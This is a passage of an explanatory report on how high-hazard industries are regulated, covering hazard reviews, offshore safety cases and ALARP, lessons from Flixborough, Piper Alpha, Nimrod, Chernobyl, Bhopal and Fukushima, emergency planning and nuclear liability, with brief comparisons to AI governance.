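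| Incident investigation | Start investigating serious accidents and near misses within 48 hours |
| Emergency planning | Prepare a plan for the whole plant |
| Compliance audits | Check at least every three years that people follow the procedures |
| Trade secrets | Give people doing safety work the information they need, even if it is confidential |

**Hazard analysis** must be done by a team that includes someone with experience of the process and someone who knows the method. In a hazard and operability study, one of the methods the standard allows, the team goes through the plant section by section and asks what would happen if a flow, temperature or pressure departed from its intended value. For a reactor's cooling water, the team might consider "no flow", identify a failed pump as a possible cause and overheating as a result, and then ask whether the temperature alarm would sound in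 time. The analysis will miss any hazard that nobody on the team thinks of. The employer must act on the team's recommendations and update the analysis at least every five years.

**Mechanical integrity** covers equipment such as tanks, pipes, relief valves and alarms. The employer must inspect each item as often as good engineering practice requires, record the results, and correct defects before further use or take other steps to keep operation safe. If a vessel's wall is 12 millimetres thick, must be at least 8, and loses half a millimetre a year to corrosion, it will reach the minimum in eight years. Under a widely used industry code, the next inspection would be due within half that time, or four years.

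**Management of change** applies to every change in chemicals, technology, equipment or procedures, except replacing a part with one that meets the same specification. Before a change, the employer must consider its technical basis, its effects on safety, any new instructions it requires, how long it will last and who must authorise it. The employer must also train the affected workers before the modified plant starts up.

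### An unreviewed change at Flixborough

A chemical works at Flixborough, England, shows what can happen without such a review. The plant made a raw material for nylon by passing hot cyclohexane, a liquid much like petrol, through six reactors in a row. On 27 March 1974, staff found that the fifth was cracked and leaking. They removed it and connected the fourth to the sixth with a temporary pipe, whose layout they sketched in chalk on the workshop floor, according to Chemistry World. Jenson, Lawford and colleagues report in *Safety under scrutiny* that nobody made engineering drawings or calculations, and that the man who approved the pipe was not qualified for his post.

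On 1 June, the pipe failed and a cloud of vapour exploded. The blast killed 28 people, 18 of them in the control room. It was a Saturday, and many more people would have been there on a working day. The official inquiry's report, *The Flixborough disaster* (Department of Employment, 1975), noted that the works engineer had left early in the year. After that, no mechanical engineer on the site had the qualifications or authority to deal with a novel problem.

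A simple calculation would have shown the danger. The working pressure, multiplied by the area of a 28-inch opening, gives a thrust of about 35 tonnes at each end of the temporary pipe. Because the pipe was bent, the two thrusts were out of line and tended to twist it. The flexible joints at its ends were not designed to resist such sideways forces.

The crack followed another improvised change. According to Mundy in *Flixborough 50 Years On*, staff had sprayed cooling water on the outside of the reactor to deal with an earlier small leak. The water contained nitrates, which can crack steel under stress.

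The inquiry concluded that the temporary pipe had destroyed the integrity of a well-designed plant. Under a rival theory, described by IChemE, water mixed with the hot cyclohexane and boiled suddenly, causing a surge in pressure. One supporter of this theory thinks a decision to stop the reactors' stirrers contributed. If so, a proper review should have covered that change too.

### Safety management in aviation

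Airlines use a similar approach, called a safety management system. The FAA has required US airlines to have one since 2018, and in 2024 it extended the requirement to charter operators and many aircraft manufacturers. The system has four parts: a safety policy with a named executive responsible for it, a process for assessing risks, checks on whether the controls work, and training and communication.

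Suppose an airline sees in its flight data that its pilots are approaching one airport too fast more often than before. It finds that controllers are waiting too long to tell crews to descend. The airline estimates how likely an accident is and how bad it could be, agrees on a new procedure with the controllers, and trains its pilots. It then monitors the data, and if fast approaches remain common, it has to try something else.

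When inspecting such a system, several aviation authorities check whether each part is present, suitable for the company, operating and effective. An inspector can judge only the first two by reading a manual. For the others, the inspector might choose one hazard report, find out who assessed it and what they changed, ask pilots whether they know about the change, and look for its effect in the data.

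Boeing had already adopted a safety management system when an expert panel created by Congress examined the company's safety culture. The panel read more than 4,000 pages of company documents and drew on more than 250 interviews. It reported in 2024 that the procedures were complex and kept changing, which confused employees, and that senior managers and other staff saw the company's safety culture differently.

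### Can inspectors see past the paperwork?

A common objection to such rules is that companies will produce documents without changing how they behave. The President's Commission described a similar problem in 1979, when it found that people had come to equate meeting the regulations with being safe. OSHA wrote in its 2007 instructions for refinery inspections that large plants typically had extensive process safety documents but had not adequately put them into practice. The objection also applies to AI developers' frontier safety frameworks, which are their published plans for testing their most capable models and acting on the results.

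Inspectors can check how a plant is run as well as what its documents say. A company's file of approved changes lists only the changes that someone reviewed, so inspectors can look for unreviewed ones by starting with the plant itself or the maintenance records. For example, they can look for a new pipe and then ask for the review that should have come before it. They can also ask an operator to demonstrate an emergency shutdown and compare the steps with the written procedure.

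A small sample can reveal a widespread problem. If 1 change in 10 skips the review, an inspector who picks 20 changes at random has an 88% chance of finding at least one that did. If only 1 in 50 skips it, the chance falls to 33%. A rare lapse can still cause a disaster, so inspectors also need to know which changes are most dangerous. The NRC is relying more on that kind of judgement. In March 2026, it approved a programme of baseline inspections that Nuclear News called leaner and more risk-focused.

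## What is a safety case, and how does a regulator test one?

A safety case is an operator's argument that its system is safe enough. The regulator looks for flaws in the argument, and nobody may run the system until the regulator accepts it. Inspectors who sample a plant's work can find lapses, but they rarely know the plant as well as the people who run it, so a safety case regime puts the burden of proof on the operator.

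Britain formally introduced safety cases for nuclear plants in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Other industries later adopted them. Safety cases now cover high-rise buildings and have been proposed for AI models. The best-documented version is for offshore oil and gas, where Britain adopted safety cases after a disaster.

### Piper Alpha and the Cullen inquiry

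On the night of 6 July 1988, gas leaked and exploded on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea, and the fire destroyed the platform. The leak probably happened because staff tried to restart a pump without knowing that someone had removed a safety valve, according to a summary of the official inquiry in Hansard (1990), the record of debates in Parliament. The disaster killed 165 workers and two rescuers (Pape, 1992, *The Role of QRA in Offshore Safety Cases*). Many of the workers died from smoke in the accommodation block, where they had gathered to wait for helicopters that could not land.

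Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, spent two years on the inquiry. He found that the platform's operator had taken a dangerously superficial approach to major hazards, as The Press and Journal's *Piper Alpha Cullen report left no stone unturned* recounts. The government accepted all 106 of his recommendations. One made the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which already covered most British workplaces, the single regulator for offshore safety. Barrell (1992), who then ran HSE's offshore division, describes the specialist inspectorate that Cullen wanted.

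Cullen also recommended that every installation have a safety case. According to the government's statement in Hansard (1990), the case had to cover the company's safety management, its controls on major hazards, a temporary refuge, and the means of evacuation and rescue. An offshore crew needs a refuge because it cannot walk away from a fire. Mansfield (1992), who compared safety cases on land and at sea, noted how much offshore installations must rely on themselves because they are isolated.

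The government made the first offshore safety case regulations in November 1992. Companies submitted 216 cases for existing installations by the deadline a year later, according to HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995). Operating an installation without an accepted case became illegal at the end of November 1995. HSE estimated that compliance would cost the industry £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion by then.

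The current law is *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*. On 6 April 2026, amendments described in HSE's *Public consultation response* extended it to offshore carbon storage and hydrogen production. For oil and gas, HSE and the government's offshore environmental regulator operate jointly as the Offshore Major Accident Regulator, according to HSE's *Safety Cases*.

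### The life of an offshore safety case

If a company plans a new gas platform in British waters, the company that will operate the platform is responsible for its safety case. For a mobile drilling rig, the owner is responsible. While engineers are still designing the platform, the operator sends the regulator a description of the design and a summary of the options it considered and how it chose between them, and the regulator comments. The operator must also appoint an independent verifier to examine safety-critical equipment, which is anything that could cause a major accident if it failed or that exists to prevent or limit one.

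The case itself must show that:

- the company's management system will keep it within the law and control its contractors;
- the company has proper arrangements for auditing that system;
- the company has identified every hazard that could cause a major accident;
- it has assessed the likelihood and consequences of those accidents, and has suitable measures to control the risks.

The operator must also describe the platform, its safe operating limits, its refuge and its evacuation arrangements, and summarise how workers took part in preparing the case. It must submit all this at least six months before operations start.

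The Offshore Major Accident Regulator's *Framework Diagram* (2021) sets out the steps and deadlines for assessing a safety case. In the first 15 days, a manager reviews the whole case and returns it if it has little prospect of acceptance. Otherwise, specialists in subjects such as fire or structures each receive instructions on what to examine. When a specialist finds a gap, the regulator sends the operator a formal issue, and the specialist reviews the reply and can reject it. The assessment manager then combines the findings into a recommendation, and a separate decision maker accepts or refuses the case by day 180. For a drilling rig or a major change to an existing platform, the limit is 90 days.

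The specialists are testing an argument, so a list of safety equipment is not enough. The 2006 edition of HSE's *Assessment Principles for Offshore Safety Cases (APOSC)* asks operators to identify possible further safety measures, estimate the benefit of each, and explain which are reasonably practicable. The operator can't merely refer to another document for an essential part of the argument.

HSE's 1995 evaluation gives some idea of what this questioning achieves. By March of that year, assessors had sent companies 588 notes about issues that would or might prevent acceptance. HSE also analysed notes of all kinds from a small number of cases and found that about 10% led to tangible improvements, such as engineering changes, while 45% led the company to clarify its argument and 45% to supply more information. One rig's owner agreed to add heat protection to the routes between the refuge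 and the lifeboats. HSE could not measure the indirect effect of assessment but suggested it could be at least as large, because companies that expect a thorough assessment may correct problems before submitting a case.

HSE gave companies a chance to resolve every serious issue, and by March 1995 it had made no final refusals of safety cases. The owner of one drilling rig failed to show that the risks to its crew were tolerable and would not commit to upgrades. The owner withdrew its case and stopped marketing the rig in Britain. Because some of the worst cases are withdrawn before a final decision, a low refusal rate is weak evidence that a regulator is lenient.

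Under the current law, a company can appeal to a government minister if the regulator refuses to accept its safety case, but the refusal stands during the appeal. The regulator can also order changes to a case it has already accepted. If it rejects the company's revisions, it can suspend the case, and the platform must then stop operating.

Once the platform is running, the operator must follow the procedures in its safety case. Breaking them is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison. The law allows the operator to depart from them when following them would be less safe and there is no time to revise the case. The assessment also gives inspectors a list of things to check on board, such as whether the operator has made the improvements it promised.

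HSE inspectors found 616 instances of non-compliance on 102 offshore installations in 2024 and rated 30% of the topics they inspected as poor or unacceptable (Moore, 2025, *Nearly One-Third of Offshore Safety Checks Fail to Meet Standards*). Acceptance of a safety case doesn't guarantee that the crew follows it. An HSE information sheet (2025) lists failure to comply with the safety case as a particular problem late in an installation's life.

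Before making a major change, such as moving the platform to another field, the operator must revise the case and have the regulator accept the revision. The operator must also review the whole case at least every five years to check that it "continues to be fundamentally sound", in the words of HSE's *Thorough Reviews*. A final revision covers how the operator will dismantle the platform.

### How safe is safe enough?

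An operator could always add another safety measure, so the regulator needs a test for when the operator has done enough. In Britain that test is ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), under which a company can stop only when the cost of a further measure would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. The 1992 regulations required companies to show directly that major accident risks met this test. Since 2005, companies have had to show that they will comply with safety law, which contains the same test, and HSE's assessment principles state that the standard is no lower.

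Here is an illustrative calculation. Once in 1,000 years, a gas fire would block a platform's route to the lifeboats and kill 10 people. A heat shield would save 8 of them. The platform will operate for another 20 years, so on average the shield would save

8 lives × 0.001 per year × 20 years = 0.16 lives

If the operator values preventing a death at £2 million, the shield is worth £320,000. It costs £800,000, or 2.5 times as much, so it would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. Under ALARP, however, the operator can refuse to fit it only if the cost is *grossly* disproportionate to the benefit. The law sets no exact multiple, but if the threshold here were 3, the operator would have to fit the shield. Moving the living quarters to a separate platform would cost £60 million. Even if that saved all 10 people, the benefit would be worth only £400,000. The cost would be 150 times the benefit,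 so the operator would not have to make the move.

The result depends heavily on the inputs. If the fire happens once in 5,000 years instead of once in 1,000, or if the platform has four years left instead of 20, the shield is worth only £64,000 and costs 12.5 times that. The arithmetic can therefore discourage spending on old platforms, even though their equipment has had the longest to wear out. Assessors need to question the estimates as well as check the multiplication. In one early case, HSE challenged a platform's upper boundary for ALARP, and the operator brought forward safety upgrades, including fireproofing for structural supports, by up to a year.

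American nuclear regulation uses a related principle for radiation, "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). A plant must keep doses below the legal limit and reduce them further where that is reasonable. The usual justification is the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that the risk of cancer is proportional to the dose, however small the dose.

In May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider both the model and the principle, and to revise its rules wholesale. The commission proposed its broad overhaul in July 2026. Critics of ALARA argue that nobody has demonstrated harm at very low doses, and that plants therefore spend money on reductions with no known benefit. Guerra and Khlaaf (2025), in *Fission for Algorithms*, a report for the AI Now Institute, object that the government has no well-researched and tested replacement. They also argue that pressure to build reactors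 quickly for AI data centres and the NRC's reduced independence will distort the weighing of costs and benefits.

Direct evidence is unlikely to settle the matter. Suppose 10,000 people each receive an extra millisievert, a fraction of what most people get from natural sources in a year. A common estimate is that a dose of one sievert, 1,000 times as much, adds about 5 percentage points to a person's risk of fatal cancer. Under the linear model, the extra millisievert would cause

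10,000 people × 0.001 sieverts × 0.05 = 0.5 deaths

If there is a safe threshold above that dose, the dose would cause no cancer deaths. Roughly 2,000 of the 10,000 people would die of cancer anyway, so no study of them could detect the difference. The dispute is largely about what a regulator should assume when it cannot measure the effect.

### Building and attacking an argument

ALARP sets how much safety an operator must provide, but the operator still has to show that its measures will work. Suppose the operator of an invented platform with a crew of 60 makes the **claim** that the crew can survive a gas fire until rescued. The operator first states the setting: the fire is fed by the largest leak its engineers consider credible, and a rescue vessel can arrive within an hour.

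The next element is a **strategy**, a way of dividing the claim into parts that someone can check. Here the strategy is to follow the crew from the alarm to the rescue, which gives three **sub-claims**, each with its own **evidence** and **assumptions**.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone can reach the refuge in 10 minutes | Timed drills by day and night | The fire leaves at least one route open |
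| The air in the refuge stays breathable for an hour | A leak test and a smoke calculation | The ventilation closes when the alarm sounds |
| The crew can then get from the refuge to the rescue vessel | Heat calculations for the route and lifeboat launch tests | The sea is calm enough to launch the lifeboats |

The evidence for the second sub-claim works as follows. Smoke surrounds the refuge and leaks in. If outside air replaces a fraction *λ* of the air inside each hour and mixes evenly, then after *t* hours the concentration of smoke inside, as a share of the concentration outside, is

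1 − e^(−*λt*)

Suppose the air becomes dangerous when this share reaches 10%. That happens after about 0.105/*λ* hours. When the refuge was new, the leak test gave a *λ* of 0.05, so the crew had about two hours, twice what they needed. (A real assessment is more detailed. HSE's *Modelling smoke and gas ingress into offshore temporary refuges*, for example, covers flammable and toxic gases as well as smoke.)

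Five years later, the door seals have worn and a new test gives a *λ* of 0.15. The air now becomes dangerous after 42 minutes, but the rescue vessel may not arrive for 60. The second sub-claim is false, so the operator can no longer support the main claim. Excellent results from the drills and the lifeboat tests don't compensate, because the crew needs all three sub-claims to hold. The operator could replace the seals and test again, or station the rescue vessel closer and change the claim to match, but it could not keep relying on the old test result.

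Safety engineers call a finding like this a **defeater**, meaning a reason to doubt a claim or the reasoning behind it. The worn seals show that a sub-claim is false. Other defeaters show that correct evidence doesn't support the claim. For instance, the technicians may have tested the refuge with its doors shut, whereas in a fire 60 people would keep opening them. The test result would be correct, but it wouldn't show that the crew could breathe for an hour.

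An assessor can also question the strategy, because following the crew from the alarm onwards leaves out an explosion that wrecks the refuge before anyone reaches it. The assumptions may also fail together. If the fire cuts the power, the ventilation may not close and the lights on the escape route may go out. HSE's 1995 evaluation describes a real platform where assessors questioned the emergency power supply for the refuge's ventilation, and the operator had to modify it.

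Goal Structuring Notation is a way to draw such an argument as a chart. Claims go in rectangles, strategies in parallelograms and evidence in circles, and arrows connect them. Other shapes show the context and assumptions, and a small diamond marks a claim that nobody has yet supported.

### Nimrod and the problem of paper safety

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. *Leadership & culture, principles & professionalism, simplicity & safety* (Haddon-Cave, 2013) explains that leaking fuel had ignited on an exposed hot pipe. Haddon-Cave, a senior lawyer, led the official review of the accident.

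The Nimrod had a safety case, finished the year before. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, wrote it with a team from the Ministry of Defence, and the defence company QinetiQ was the independent adviser, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*. It took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. Haddon-Cave's review, quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, called it "a lamentable job from start to finish". It was full of errors and missed the most important dangers.

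The review traced the failure to a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. A long record of safe flying can rule out frequent failures but not rare ones. People who already believed the aircraft was safe treated the safety case as a form to complete. In a later speech, Haddon-Cave (2017) called the result a culture of "paper safety". He criticised the military's safety cases for excessive length, obscure language, routine outsourcing, too little input from operators, and audits that checked only whether people had followed the process.

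Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in 2011 that the method encourages this kind of error. People asked to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't. This confirmation bias can affect honest and competent engineers. She proposed that analysts instead look for ways the system could be unsafe.

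Haddon-Cave similarly proposed that the armed forces replace safety cases with "risk cases". Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence considered the idea and rejected it. But a team can search for defeaters under either name. On the invented platform, the team would list ways for the crew to die in the refuge, look for evidence of each, and record which ones it had not ruled out. An assessor could then judge the search as well as the conclusion. A case with no recorded doubts would be suspicious, because few teams can examine a complex system without finding any.

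Another safeguard is to have someone with no stake in the answer challenge the operator's judgment. The offshore regulations require the operator to record any reservations the independent verifier has about the list of safety-critical equipment or the plan for checking it, and to consider them before declaring the equipment suitable. Yet the Nimrod case had an independent adviser too, and independence is of little use if the challenger lacks information or examines only the paperwork. HSE's 2025 information sheet describes offshore operators who did not tell verifiers about critical defects, and verifiers who often confirmed only that checks had taken place, not that the equipment was in good condition.

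Some researchers have tried to make arguments easier to judge by calculating a level of confidence in the main claim. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed these methods in 2017, found little evidence that they were trustworthy, and showed that they could produce implausible results. Suppose, as a crude example, that an analyst has 90% confidence in each of the refuge argument's three sub-claims and takes the average. If the worn seals reduce confidence in the second to zero, the average is still 60%, although the main claim has failed. Multiplying the figures avoids that mistake, but it assumes that the sub-claims are independent, and a power cut could defeat several at once. The 90% figures are also judgements, and calculating with them doesn't make them more accurate.

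Estimates of accident risk have a similar weakness. In HSE's 1995 evaluation, most managers found them useful for ranking dangers, but some doubted the predicted numbers of deaths. Assessors found fundamental flaws in how one rig's owner had applied numerical risk assessment. When the government revised the offshore regulations in 2005, it dropped the specific requirement for these assessments and left companies to judge when they needed them.

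A case can also be sound when the regulator accepts it and wrong a few years later, as with the refuge's door seals. Feakins and colleagues stress that a safety case should develop with the system, from early design until it goes out of use. Offshore cases are supposed to work like this, but keeping them current has made them longer. Burger (2019), in *Post Implementation Review (PIR) of The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive)*, collected the views of companies, safety representatives and regulators for HSE. Most respondents thought a safety case was the most effective way to control major hazards offshore, though all the respondents worked within the regime and some had helped to create it. Respondents also generally felt that the cases kept growing and were becoming harder to use.

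Haddon-Cave recommended shorter safety cases, written by the people who run the system. Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* lists the qualities his review asked for, including that a case be succinct, "home-grown" and in proportion to the risk. A supervisor can use a short case to check whether a planned job is within its assumptions, and a crew member who helped write it is more likely to notice when an assumption stops being true. In 1995, HSE's evaluation found that few offshore workers had taken any part in preparing a case, and that about a third of the workers' safety representatives felt poorly informed about theirs.

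Using AI to draft safety cases could leave the people who run the system even less involved in writing them. Guerra and Khlaaf describe plans by technology and nuclear companies, including Microsoft and Westinghouse, to use language models to speed up nuclear licensing. They object that the purpose of licensing is to reason about the plant, compare possible designs and explain why the chosen one is safe. If engineers let a model write the argument, they may never do that reasoning themselves.

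## How do regimes limit harm once an accident has begun?

Even a sound safety case leaves some chance of an accident, so regulators also require measures that limit the harm. The first measures work without human decisions. Equipment shuts the process down, walls contain what escapes, and distance protects the neighbours. Emergency crews and evacuation plans come next. Regulators may also ground or recall other products of the same kind. Compensation comes last and can take decades.

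### Shutdown and containment

An automatic shutdown system compares measurements such as pressure and temperature with fixed limits, and stops the process when one of them crosses its limit. In a reactor, it inserts rods that absorb neutrons, and the nuclear reaction normally stops within seconds. Nobody has to diagnose the fault first. (An airliner in flight has no equivalent, because it isn't safe until it lands.)

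A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, and this heat damaged the core at Three Mile Island. In a reactor that has run for months, it starts at about 6% of full power and falls to roughly 1% after an hour and about 0.5% after a day. The Three Mile Island reactor produced about 2,800 megawatts of heat at full power, so 1% was about 28 megawatts, enough to boil away about 40 tonnes of water an hour.

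Shutdown systems can also be badly designed. At Chernobyl, the control rods had graphite sections that briefly strengthened the reaction at the bottom of the core as the rods went in, which contributed to the power surge that destroyed the reactor.

If the fuel melts, containment is the next barrier. Three Mile Island had a full containment building of thick reinforced concrete. Chernobyl had strong enclosures around some of its pipes, but only an ordinary industrial hall above the reactor. Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, where fuel melted in three reactors in 2011, had smaller containments that leaked when they overheated.

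The table compares releases of iodine-131, which collects in the thyroid and can cause cancer. The Chernobyl figures come from the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2022), the Fukushima figures from a table by the French nuclear safety authority (ASNR), *Comparaison entre les principales caractéristiques des conséquences des accidents nucléaires*, and the Three Mile Island figures from an encyclopedia article, *Three Mile Island accident*. A petabecquerel (PBq) is a million billion atomic decays per second.

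| | Three Mile Island | Fukushima | Chernobyl |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Containment | Full, stayed intact | Smaller, leaked | None over the reactor |
| Iodine-131 in the fuel | About 2,400 PBq | About 6,000 PBq | 3,200 PBq |
| Iodine-131 released to the air | Less than 0.001 PBq | About 120 PBq | About 1,760 PBq |
| Share released | Less than 1 part in 3 million | About 2% | 50–60% |

Chernobyl released more than two million times as much iodine as Three Mile Island. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the two million people living around Three Mile Island received, on average, about one sixth of the radiation dose from a chest X-ray.

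Containment buildings explain only part of why Chernobyl released far more iodine than Three Mile Island. Chernobyl's reactor exploded and its graphite burned for days, while at Three Mile Island most of the iodine dissolved in water or stuck to metal surfaces. But the containment kept that water and metal inside, which also gave the iodine time to decay. Iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so after 80 days only about a thousandth remains. Gases such as xenon are harder to contain because they don't dissolve or stick as easily. Fukushima released 7,300 PBq of xenon-133, more than Chernobyl's 6,500.

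### Distance and the Seveso rules

Few chemical sites could enclose all their dangerous materials in a containment building, so they rely more on distance to limit harm. In July 1976, a cloud containing dioxin, a highly toxic by-product, escaped from a chemical plant near Seveso in northern Italy. The authorities did not start evacuating the worst-affected area until 16 days later. The disaster led European states to adopt a common policy on major industrial accidents, according to Luxembourg's labour inspectorate, ITM. The current law, the European Union's *Directive 2012/18/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012), is known as Seveso III.

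The directive sorts sites into two tiers by the quantity of dangerous substances they hold. Chlorine puts a site in the lower tier at 10 tonnes and in the upper tier at 25 tonnes. For substances with similar hazards, the directive adds together each quantity's share of its threshold. For example, 15 tonnes of chlorine is 60% of the upper-tier threshold for chlorine, and 100 tonnes of ammonia is 50% of the one for ammonia. A site holding both reaches 110% and is therefore in the upper tier.

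Operators in both tiers must notify the authorities and write a policy for preventing major accidents. Upper-tier operators must also produce a safety report and an internal emergency plan, according to a summary by Germany's environment agency, Umweltbundesamt (2019).

Quantity is easy to check, but it is a poor guide to who would get hurt. A small store beside a school may be more dangerous than a large one in open country. Authorities must therefore consider safe distances when they decide on new sites, changes to existing ones, and new housing or roads nearby. Article 13 of the European Union directive requires even lower-tier operators to supply information about their risks for these decisions on request. This control works best before anyone builds. Where homes already surround a refinery, the authorities can refuse more of them, but moving the existing ones is expensive and unpopular.

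### Equipment for the emergency crew

On 20 April 2010, gas from the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico exploded on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig and killed 11 workers. The blowout preventer, a stack of valves on the seabed that should have sealed the well, failed. The well was under 1,500 metres of water, and its operator, BP, had no cap ready. Engineers lowered a steel dome, which clogged with ice-like crystals of gas and water. They then pumped in heavy mud, which the flow pushed back out. A new cap stopped the oil in July, after 87 days.

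BP did have a spill response plan for the region. It listed walruses among the wildlife at risk, although none live in the Gulf.

A cap that stopped the well after three weeks could have kept about three-quarters of the oil underground, assuming a steady flow, though it could not have saved the 11 workers. American regulators have since required companies drilling such wells to have access to a capping stack (a heavy set of valves that fits over a leaking well), equipment to collect any oil the stack can't hold back, and the ships and underwater robots to install it all. The stack must pass regular tests. Companies can share the equipment, and industry groups keep it ready on the Gulf coast.

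The Fukushima plant had plenty of emergency equipment, but one flood disabled most of it. An earthquake on 11 March 2011 cut the plant off from the electricity grid. The three running reactors shut down automatically and diesel generators started, as designed. Less than an hour later, a tsunami flooded most of the generators, switchboards and batteries, and wrecked the seawater cooling pumps. The equipment was meant to provide several layers of protection, but much of it was low down on the same site. One air-cooled generator on higher ground survived and kept two other reactors safe.

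In 2012, the NRC ordered American plants to prepare for losing normal power and cooling at every reactor on a site at once, whatever the cause. The response has three phases:

- The crew first relies on installed equipment, such as batteries and pumps driven by steam.
- Staff then connect portable pumps and generators, which the plant must store where floods, earthquakes and storms are unlikely to destroy them.
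- Heavier equipment arrives from two national depots, in Memphis and Phoenix, which aim to deliver it within 24 hours.

This approach doesn't require anyone to predict which event will disable the installed systems, but the portable equipment must survive that event too. When the NRC made the requirements permanent in 2019, a majority of its commissioners removed a staff proposal to make plants protect the equipment against recalculated flood and earthquake hazards.

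### Plans for the neighbours

Plans for the area around an American reactor cover two zones. Within about 10 miles, the main danger is the radioactive cloud, and the plans aim to avoid or reduce people's dose from it, according to the NRC's *Emergency Planning Zones*. Within about 50 miles, the main concern is contaminated food and water, according to *Emergency Preparedness at Nuclear Plants* by the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade body.

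In the inner zone, officials can tell people to leave or stay indoors, and can hand out potassium iodide, which stops the thyroid from absorbing radioactive iodine. The federal rule in the eCFR requires plants to estimate how long an evacuation would take. If a radioactive cloud will arrive in two hours and evacuation would take five, many people would be safer indoors than in traffic.

Each US nuclear power plant must practise its emergency plan with state and local authorities at least every two years. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) inspects these exercises and the Federal Emergency Management Agency evaluates them, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Emergency Preparedness at Nuclear Power Plants*.

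Evacuation also does harm. Fukushima prefecture has attributed more than 2,000 deaths, many among elderly people, to the strain of evacuation and displacement after the 2011 disaster. PolicyRisk's *NRC Weighs Whether Nuclear Emergency Rules Could Do More Harm* reports that the NRC acknowledges studies linking long displacement to extra deaths among vulnerable groups. As part of its July 2026 overhaul, the commission proposed that protective measures should produce "more benefit than harm", according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*.

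The same proposal would let any reactor use a flexible planning zone, which is now open mainly to small and novel designs. Under the existing version, the zone covers the area where someone could receive more than 10 millisieverts in four days. If the applicant calculates that doses outside the fence would stay below that level, it needs no off-site zone. Operators of very small reactors would therefore avoid preparing an unnecessary 10-mile plan. But the size of the zone depends on the applicant's own analysis of possible accidents, and if that analysis is wrong, prevention and emergency planning could both fail. The NRC expected to publish the final rule in December 2026, according to Nuclear News' *NRC shares more on reactor licensing proposed rule at virtual Q&A* (2026).

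Under the Seveso III directive, the operator of an upper-tier chemical site plans for accidents inside the site, and the authorities use the operator's information to plan for the area outside. Operators and authorities must review and test their plans at least every three years. At the end of 2014, under the previous version of the directive, 407 upper-tier sites, about one in eight, had no external plan. People who live near an upper-tier site must receive instructions on what to do in an accident without having to ask.

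In Bhopal, India, people living near a chemical plant had no such instructions. On the night of 2 December 1984, about 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic chemical used to make pesticides, escaped from the plant, which was run by a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide. (Seveso III's upper-tier threshold for this chemical is 150 kilograms.) The refrigeration meant to keep the liquid cool was switched off, and the flare meant to burn escaping gas was out of service. Thousands of people died. Many ran from the gas, although a wet cloth over the face might have given some protection, and local doctors did not know what had poisoned their patients.

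In 1985, a leak from a Union Carbide plant in West Virginia sent more than 100 people to hospital. Americans discovered that they often knew no more about the plants near them than the people of Bhopal had known before the 1984 gas leak there. In 1986, Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act, which requires companies to tell state and local officials which hazardous chemicals they store, and to report dangerous releases immediately. Local committees that include firefighters, health workers and residents use the information to write emergency plans. Many manufacturers must also publish their yearly releases of toxic chemicals. The law doesn't limit what a plant may store, but the information it makes available lets neighbours object before an accident.

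### Grounding and recall

An accident may reveal a fault that many other products share. Aviation regulators can then ground every aircraft of the type, and regulators of cars and medical devices can order recalls.

It is hard to decide when the evidence is strong enough to take a technology out of use. After the first 737 MAX crash, the FAA told pilots how to respond to the fault but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. An internal FAA analysis soon afterwards estimated that without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. China grounded the aircraft one day after the second crash, Europe two days after it, and the FAA three days after it. The US grounding lasted 20 months.

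A regulator can ground aircraft within hours because it knows who operates each one, but nobody can recall every downloaded copy of an AI model.

### Who pays

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 created a system to compensate the public after an American nuclear accident, and capped what the industry has to pay. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives the amounts as of July 2025:

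- Each site carries $500 million of private insurance.
- If the damage exceeds that, the owners of all 95 reactors in the pool contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion in total.
- If that may not be enough, they can owe a further 5%, or about $0.75 billion in total.

The layers of coverage add up to about $16.3 billion. If damages exceed that, Congress must decide whether to provide more. The Congressional Research Service (2025) describes the second layer as industry self-insurance because owners pay into it only after an accident.

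After Three Mile Island, insurers gave evacuated families money for living expenses. They eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, and the last lawsuit ended in 2003. Price-Anderson, the US system for compensating victims of nuclear accidents, has never had to cover an accident on the scale of Fukushima. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated the total cost of that accident at 21.5 trillion yen, then about $190 billion, including the clean-up of the plant itself, which Price-Anderson doesn't cover.

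Critics argue that the cap weakens prevention because owners don't pay for damage above it. The owner of the damaged reactor also pays no more per reactor into the second layer than any other owner. Suppose an accident did $100 billion of damage to the public, leaving about $84 billion uncovered. If the chance of such an accident is one in a million per reactor each year, the cap is worth $84,000 a year to each reactor's owner. That is less than a tenth of the $1.1 million average insurance premium for a site with one reactor. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the cap is worth $8.4 million a year. The size of the subsidy is hard to settle because nobody can measure such a rate directly.

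Defenders reply that the cap encouraged companies to build reactors and that the pool guarantees victims some money. They also argue that owners have enough to lose without unlimited liability, because an accident can destroy a plant worth billions, and that most companies would go bankrupt long before paying $100 billion. Japan's experience supports the last point. Japanese law sets no limit on an operator's liability, but Fukushima's owner, TEPCO, could not pay, and the government had to finance the compensation. The argument is weaker for a large company with many reactors, which could afford far more than $158 million for each.

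### Preparing for failure

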